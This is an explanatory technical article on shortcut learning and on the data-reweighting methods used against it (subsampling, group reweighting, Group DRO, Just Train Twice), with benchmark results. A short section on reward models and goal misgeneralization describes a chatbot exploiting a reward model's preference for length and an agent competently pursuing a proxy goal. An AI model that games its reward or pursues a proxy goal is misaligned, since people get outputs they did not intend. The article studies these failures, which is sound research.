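# Data reweighting and counterfactual augmentation against spurious correlations

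## What a shortcut is and how it is measured

Training data usually contains patterns that nobody meant the model to learn. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the correct answer that holds in the training data but may not hold where people later use the model. A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on because of such a link. For example, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that were supposed to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. One family of remedies changes the training data by dropping some examples, giving others more weight, or writing new ones in which the link between the cue and the correct answer does not hold.

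Larger models still have this problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) draws this conclusion from 194 public models that link images with text.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Waterbirds is a standard test case for shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model could classify about 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

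A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of label and cue. Waterbirds has four:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The minority groups are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, where the background suggests the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues identify waterbirds on land as the smallest group, and all four counts in *ExMap* (2024) agree with theirs. Some later papers swap the bird names. Kirichenko and colleagues give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water, as does *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The same two groups remain the minority after the swap, but it can confuse anyone who compares results group by group.

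The core feature is the property the label should depend on, here the bird's appearance. Which property is core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious cue. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling that more careful collection would remove.

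Why would a model use the background at all, when the bird is in every picture? Most of the answer lies in the usual training objective, empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. The model can use any feature that lowers the average penalty, including one unrelated to the bird. According to the survey, ERM tends to favour a cue that is easier to learn or less noisy than the core feature. A large network can then memorize the few training images where the cue fails, so training accuracy does not reveal the problem. The ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images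 in every group, but only 60.0% of the test images in the worst group.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy does little to reveal a shortcut either. A classifier that uses only the background labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95.0%, but gets every image in both minority groups wrong. A classifier that mislabels all 56 waterbirds on land and nothing else scores 98.8%. The ERM model above had an average test accuracy of 97.3%. If its worst group was the waterbirds on land, which carry about 1.2% of the weight in that average, the 40% error rate there lowered the average by only half a percentage point.

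The remedy is to compute accuracy for each group separately and report the lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy. The matching training objective replaces the average loss with the largest expected loss over groups:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $P_g$ the distribution of examples within group *g*. A low value of $\mathcal{R}$ protects against any change in the mix of groups. The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses on the four groups of pictures, so it is highest when every picture comes from the worst group, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss in that case.

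Average accuracy also depends on the makeup of the test set. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds in the test set, because a handful of waterbirds on land would give an unreliable estimate. The background-only classifier would average 50% on that test set. To report in-distribution accuracy, they weight the accuracy of each of the four groups by its share of the training data, which brings the classifier's average back to 95%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero under either weighting.

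In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that worst-group accuracy often rises as worst-case precision falls. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. A model can find more of the blond men in a photo collection by labeling more men blond, but more of those labels will then be wrong. In medical diagnosis, where false alarms can do harm, high worst-group accuracy alone would not be enough to judge whether a model is fit for use.

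### Four benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds, three datasets recur in this literature. CelebA contains photos of celebrity faces. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the cue is gender, since 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the label is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. In the training set, 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. CivilComments contains comments from online forums, labeled as toxic or non-toxic. The cue is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion, a race or a gender.

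The table gives the size of each training set and its smallest group, together with the worst-group accuracy of ERM in three studies.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Smallest group | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 60.0% | 85.5% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 41.1% | 79.7% | 57.6% |
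| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 65.7% | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without an identity term | not tested | 61.3% | 63.2% |

(The CivilComments counts follow the two-way split, identity mentioned or not, in Idrissi and colleagues; other studies divide the data differently.)

The figures in each of the first two rows differ widely, even though all three columns report the same method, ERM. The 60.0% comes from a network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with standard settings. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (held-out examples used to choose between models). Tuning probably accounts for much of the 25-point difference. A new method's gain over ERM therefore means little unless the same study measured both with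 the same tuning. Small gains on CelebA need extra caution because its test set contains only 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues put the standard deviation of one ERM result there at 3.7 points.

### What the developer knows about the groups

To sort examples into groups, someone has to record the value of the cue for each one, and that is expensive. It also requires knowing what the cue is. Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings by where such group labels are available:

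- on both the training and the validation data, so that the training method itself can use them;
- on the validation data only, where they help to choose settings and decide when to stop training;
- on neither, which Yang and colleagues consider the hardest setting but the most realistic.

Methods that use no group labels in training may still need them in validation to select the final model. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods, several of which train without group labels, and then repeated model selection using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks, fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method.

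Yang and colleagues found a partial way round this. They selected models by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any label (such as blond or not blond), which requires no knowledge of the cue. On average, these models scored less than 2 points below those selected using group labels. One likely reason is that in several of these benchmarks the worst group belongs to the rarer class. In CelebA, blond men belong to the blond class, which makes up 15% of the dataset, so a model that does badly on blond men also does badly on that class. The method should help less when a shortcut occurs in classes of equal size. In all three settings, the researchers still know the groups in the test set, which they need to report worst-group accuracy.

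### Reward models and policies

A classifier learns from correct answers. For a request such as "write a short poem" no single correct answer exists, so developers of chatbots often train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement by a human or an AI system of which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way of turning such judgements into a loss. The Bradley-Terry model of preference assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that each judgement is a noisy comparison of two strengths. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model *r* implies the probability

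$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2.

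The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so whatever the answers have in common cancels out. Any property that tends to separate preferred from rejected answers can lower the loss, even one the judges did not care about, such as length. Pairs in which the judges preferred the answer without that property correspond to the minority groups in Waterbirds.

The reward model matters because another model learns from its scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps used to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase the expected reward. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a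 language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

### Goal misgeneralization

A policy can learn a shortcut even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal, a proxy that correlated with the intended goal during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the goal that developers supply does not fully capture what they want. For example, a chatbot that writes long answers because its reward model scores longer answers higher has a misspecified goal.

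Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, a partner bot always visited them in that order, so following the bot worked. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, steering skilfully around the obstacles, even though it could observe the repeated penalties it received. As a control, the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. Both are failures to generalize, but only following the wrong bot is goal misgeneralization.

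This closely resembles a classifier's shortcut, with following the bot standing in for the correct order roughly as the background stands in for the bird. The counterpart to the minority group is the distinguishing situation, in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a situation as distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than a set amount *C* short of the best achievable return under the intended goal. Goal misgeneralization becomes a risk when such situations are rare in training, just as a classifier can do well in training by relying on the background when waterbirds on land are rare.

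A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, whereas an agent with a proxy goal competently pursues the wrong thing over many steps. In the sphere experiment, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, but competently pursuing the proxy led to a reward far below zero. The word "goal" need not imply anything about an agent's inner workings, since Shah and colleagues count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well.

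The training data limit what a classifier or agent can learn from its objective. If the 240 exceptions were missing from Waterbirds, background and bird would predict the training labels equally well, and the average loss would not favor a classifier that relies on the bird over one that relies on the background. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the parallel case in reinforcement learning goal-environment ambiguity, and proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

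## Balancing groups by dropping or reweighting training examples

The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds have little influence on training because they contribute little to the average loss. A developer who knows which images they are can discard images from the larger groups or give more weight to images from the smaller ones. Both approaches can also be applied to classes instead of groups, which requires only the class labels and no knowledge of the cue. Idrissi and colleagues compared the four resulting methods: discarding images by class (SUBY) or by group (SUBG), and reweighting them by class (RWY) or by group (RWG).

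### Four ways to balance a dataset

Class subsampling (SUBY) discards random examples from the larger classes until every class is the size of the smallest. Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, so SUBY keeps 2,226 images. Group subsampling (SUBG) does the same with groups. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so SUBG keeps 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images, or 4.7%. On CelebA it keeps 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 of 162,770, or 3.4%. Both methods choose the subset once, before training, and use only that subset throughout.

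Reweighting keeps all the data. A network learns from small random batches of examples, and class reweighting (RWY) changes the odds of drawing each example so that the classes appear equally often on average. Group reweighting (RWG) does this for groups. On Waterbirds, RWG gives each waterbird on land a 1 in 224 chance at every draw, and each landbird on land a 1 in 13,992 chance. In one epoch of 4,795 draws, a given waterbird on land therefore comes up about 21 times, and a given landbird on land about once every three epochs. A developer can get the same effect on average by leaving the odds alone and dividing each example's loss by $\hat{p}_g$, its group's share of the training data:

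$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{reweight}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The table shows how much of the training each Waterbirds group receives under each method.

| | Images kept | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4,795 | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% |
| SUBY | 2,226 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
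| RWY | 4,795 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| SUBG | 224 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| RWG | 4,795 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Only the group methods break the link between background and label. After class balancing, the background still predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. On CelebA, class balancing raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, because blond is the rarer class, but this is still far below the 25% they would make up if all four groups were balanced.

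### Group DRO

RWG sets its weights by group size alone, although a small group may be easy to learn and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), in the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed, sets them by how badly the model is doing on each group. It minimizes the highest group loss on the training data:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \hat{L}_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g\, \hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

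Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the average loss on group *g*, and *q* is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum is largest when the group with the highest average loss has all the weight.

Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so Group DRO shifts the weights gradually. Each step has three parts:

1. Multiply each group's weight by an exponential of its current loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta \hat{L}_g)$, where η sets the speed.
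2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, with each group's contribution multiplied by its weight.

Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 25%. Three have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 2, and η is 0.1. After one step, the weight of the high-loss group is 29%. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 94% after twenty steps. In practice, the loss on that group falls as training puts more weight on it, and the weights settle.

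Sagawa and colleagues also corrected for small groups, on which a model tends to do much worse in testing than in training, by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. Here $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the correction adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

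Sagawa and colleagues proved that a well-chosen set of fixed weights can also minimize the worst-case loss if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that its graph is a single bowl. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In the paper's counterexample with two data points, the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

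### How the methods compare

Idrissi and colleagues ran each of their 50 combinations of settings five times for every method and dataset. Even the class-based methods used group labels for model selection. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
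| SUBY | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| RWY | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| RWG | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| SUBG | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO leads only because of its results on MultiNLI. Its average over the other three datasets is 81.3%, the same as RWG and slightly below SUBG at 82.2%. SUBG is also much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for Group DRO.

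Only about 7% of the sentence pairs in MultiNLI contain a negation word, so the cue is no help on most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too strong a correction for such a weak shortcut. SUBG keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs (1,521 from each of six groups), and the lost data may cancel out the benefit of balancing. Group DRO can give a group extra weight while its loss is high and reduce that weight once the loss falls. Earlier MultiNLI results from Sagawa and colleagues fit this explanation. Upweighting small groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ERM, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

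SUBY did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets, and by 10 points on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that random cuts remove too many examples from the worst group. That is plausible for Waterbirds, where SUBY leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. It is less convincing for CivilComments, where SUBY cuts non-toxic comments. The smaller group in that class is comments that mention an identity, and about 11,600 of them would remain.

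### Why a smaller dataset can help

SUBG does surprisingly well given that it discards more than 95% of Waterbirds. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on memorization. An overparameterized model is large enough to fit every training example perfectly. It can do so in many ways, and the one it learns depends on how much memorization each requires.

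The toy model's inputs are a noisy core feature that indicates the label, a spurious feature that indicates the cue with little noise, and many random noise features. With enough noise features, each example has a nearly unique random pattern. The model can put weight on that pattern to get that example right without affecting its predictions on other examples.

A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples. One that relies on the core feature has to memorize every example, from any group, in which noise makes the core feature misleading. Memorizing takes large weights, and the standard training procedure, run for long enough without regularization, converges to the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights. For suitable constants, the squared size of the weights satisfies

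$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, *n* the number of all examples, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ the overall strength of the noise features. If minority examples are rare enough, relying on the spurious feature is cheaper.

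Suppose that one bird in ten in Waterbirds is too blurred or unusual to recognize. A model that relies on the bird must then memorize about 480 of the 4,795 images, while a model that relies on the background must memorize only the 240 whose background doesn't match the bird. SUBG cuts the dataset to 224 images, of which the first model must memorize about 22 and the second 112, so relying on the bird now requires less memorization. RWG keeps all 4,795 images, so the counts remain 480 and 240.

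In this toy setting, a sufficiently large model provably gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, even with reweighting, when fewer than one example in 2,000 belongs to a minority group and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature. The paper's simulations showed the same pattern at a less extreme ratio, with 10% minority examples. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models had about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than small ones.

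Real images gave similar results. On CelebA, the researchers trained increasingly wide networks with RWG-style weights. Worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60% for networks that fit the training data perfectly. With SUBG, larger networks did better, and an overparameterized network reached a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, slightly lower than the 11.3% of the narrowest reweighted network, even though SUBG discarded almost all the data.

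### Why large networks can undo reweighting

Weights matter most when a model can't avoid making some mistakes, because they determine which mistakes are penalized more. A network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to make that tradeoff. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested the effect of weights in this case, using networks trained to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. When each weighting's predictions were decided by majority vote over nine training runs, on average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% agreement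 among training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

The usual classification loss helps to explain this. Call the lead of the correct class's score over the other class's score the margin, *m*. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight *w* gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by a fixed amount, ln *w*. Under RWG, a waterbird on land has 62.5 times the weight of a landbird on land, which corresponds to a reduction of about 4.1. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all its scores, so margins grow without limit and a difference of 4.1 becomes negligible. For linear models, the boundary between the classes then settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, regardless of their weights.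 Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this effect that also covers nonlinear networks.

This suggests changing the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that shrink more slowly, as an inverse power of the margin. If the loss is 1/*m*, where *m* is the margin, a weight of 62.5 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 62.5, and this effect does not become negligible as margins grow. The paper finds that weighting works better with such losses, even in overparameterized models.

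Group DRO changes its weights during training, but that does not avoid the problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes all methods that give each example a weight, whether fixed or changing. In a linear model with a squared loss, each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, training can reach only one set of parameters that fits all the labels, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero ends at the same model as ERM. The paper extends this result to very wide neural networks, provided that the weights converge to positive values. The result does not cover SUBG because SUBG gives the discarded examples a weight of zero.

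These results apply to models trained to convergence. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to level off, while developers usually stop after three or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of their experiments and also found that weighting had an effect early in training that later faded.

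Reweighting can therefore work if something prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Two options are early stopping and an L2 penalty (also called weight decay), which discourages large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the example weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Sagawa and colleagues tested both early stopping and a strong L2 penalty with Group DRO, and the table shows the worst-group accuracy of ERM and Group DRO in each case.

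| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, trained to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Each cell gives ERM first and Group DRO second. The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. Regularization alone made ERM much worse on the two image datasets, because a network that cannot fit every example gets some wrong, and under ERM, mistakes in the smallest groups add the least to the training loss. The gains come from combining regularization with larger weights on those groups.

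When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for RWG and 10.3 for Group DRO, but by only 1.5 for SUBG. Their best RWG model on Waterbirds stopped training after about three epochs. By then a balanced sampler has drawn just under two thirds of the landbirds on land at least once, so RWG with early stopping partly amounts to subsampling. SUBG is the safer first choice for a developer with little time for tuning.

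### When class balancing helps or harms

A developer can still balance classes without group labels in the training data. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, examined when this works. They trained networks without early stopping and compared SUBY, RWY, and a version of RWY that weights the loss instead of changing the sampling.

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both forms of reweighting, until it was no better than without balancing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the minority group in the smaller class, whose few examples the model sees repeatedly. Idrissi and colleagues had reported good results for RWY on the same datasets, but they had used group labels to choose when to stop training.

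SUBY did not collapse in this way, but whether it helped depended on which class contained the small group. In CelebA, blond men are in the smaller class, so SUBY keeps all of them and removes only people who aren't blond. In Waterbirds, one of the small groups, landbirds on water, is in the larger class. SUBY shrank that class by a factor of 3.3, and worst-group accuracy fell. Idrissi and colleagues had advised against SUBY altogether. LaBonte and colleagues advise caution only when the larger class contains a small minority group, but a developer without group labels may not know whether it does.

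They also proposed a compromise called mixture balancing, which discards enough of the larger class to reach a milder ratio, such as 2:1, and then balances the rest by sampling. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 ratio leaves about 111 landbirds on water instead of 56. Mixture balancing gave the best results of the class-balancing methods on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while SUBY remained best on CelebA (74.1%).

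The same study qualifies the finding that larger networks are worse for small groups. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and found that, with the right form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising with size even after the models were large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Without balancing, or with the wrong form of it, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had instead trained their CelebA networks with group weights and, on Waterbirds, used a fixed pretrained network only to extract features.

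### Comparison with newer methods

All these methods need enough minority examples to learn from. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when there are very few. They ran nine tests on five image datasets, using two versions of four of them. In eight tests, the training set had 800 images, and each minority group had 8 of them, plus 2 in the validation set. The ninth test used microscope images of ovarian follicles, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

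Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining on balanced data with three methods from 2022 to 2024 that use explanations of a model's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC penalizes the network for sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits an image until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data. The table shows results averaged over all nine tests, with correct group labels for the methods that need them. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

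| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO more than doubled worst-group accuracy but remained well behind the best newer methods. The comparison puts it at some disadvantage because Delzer and Bender applied it to models that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. Most of those models already classified every training image correctly, which left little loss for the group weights to act on. CFKD also had more help, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. Even so, on one version of a dataset of tissue images, where the cue is the hospital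 that produced the image, CFKD reached a worst-group accuracy of 36.2%, compared with 42.1% for the uncorrected model and 75.6% for Group DRO.

Delzer and Bender did not test SUBG or RWG. With 8 images in the smallest group, SUBG would have only 32 images to train on, and RWG would show the same 8 images over and over. Neither can create new minority examples, as CFKD can. The shortage also affects the choice of settings, because a group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. When the researchers replaced the correct group labels with labels found by clustering the model's explanations, the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO fell from 75.6% to 38.6% on the tissue images. On face photos with a watermark as the cue, it rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, although only 20% of the images that the clustering assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Delzer and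 Bender attribute such unexpected gains to unreliable model selection with so few validation images.

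## Upweighting exceptions when groups are not labelled

Several methods avoid the need to label groups by estimating which training examples are the exceptions, usually in two stages. A first model trains in the ordinary way and learns the shortcut. It tends to misclassify examples where the shortcut fails, so the examples it gets wrong are likely to be from minority groups. A second model then trains on the same data with those examples upweighted.

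### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simple version of this design, known as JTT:

1. Train a model with ERM for *T* epochs, then stop.
2. Collect the error set *E*, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Train a new model on all the data, counting each example in *E* λ times.

The second model minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

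If λ is 1, this is ordinary ERM. The first model's training has to stop early because a large network would eventually fit every training example, leaving the error set empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked best when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs.

The Waterbirds error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the set. These figures and the rates that Liu and colleagues give for the other groups imply an error set of about 258 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. With λ = 50, the 49 waterbirds on land count as 2,450 images. The 7 that the first model classified correctly count once each, so the whole group counts as 2,457 images out of a new total of 17,437. The table shows how λ changes each group's share of the training.

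| λ | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, water | Landbird, land | Background matches bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1.2% | 3.8% | 22.0% | 73.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 7.9% | 27.5% | 60.3% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 14.1% | 20.4% | 44.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are not exceptions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model gets them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit seems to come from balancing the classes. Which images from each group are in the error set hardly matters, since accuracy was still 86.0% after the researchers replaced each image with another from the same group.

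### Variations on the design

Learning from Failure, a method from 2020, trains the two models side by side and deliberately makes the first one worse. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the first model uses the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence on the model by $p^q$. With *q* = 0.5, an example with *p* = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence, while one with *p* = 0.04 keeps only 20%. The first model therefore concentrates on examples it already finds easy. The second model weights each example by

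$$W = \frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B + \log p_D}$$

where $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to the correct label. Suppose a waterbird on water has $p_B = 0.95$ and $p_D = 0.6$, and a waterbird on land has $p_B = 0.1$ and $p_D = 0.4$. Their weights are 0.09 and 0.72, so the exception counts about eight times as much.

Environment inference uses the first model to divide the training data into two sets, called environments. The best-known version, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL, 2021), looks for the division on which the first model is most inconsistent. If that model relies on the background, it could lower its loss by being more confident on images where the background matches the bird and less confident on the rest. A division along those lines recovers the exceptions. The second model then trains with a penalty on this kind of inconsistency.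 Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, give the objective, which for a model *f* amounts to

$$\sum_{e} \mathcal{R}_e(f) + \lambda \sum_{e} \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha} \mathcal{R}_e(\alpha f)\Big|_{\alpha=1} \right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_e$ is the average loss in environment *e*, α multiplies all of the model's scores, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when no small change in confidence would lower the loss in either environment.

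The inferred environments can also be used with other training objectives. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested EIIL on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the cue. The inferred environments matched the true groups for over 95% of the examples. Average test accuracy was 58.5% with the objective above and 68.2% with Group DRO in its place.

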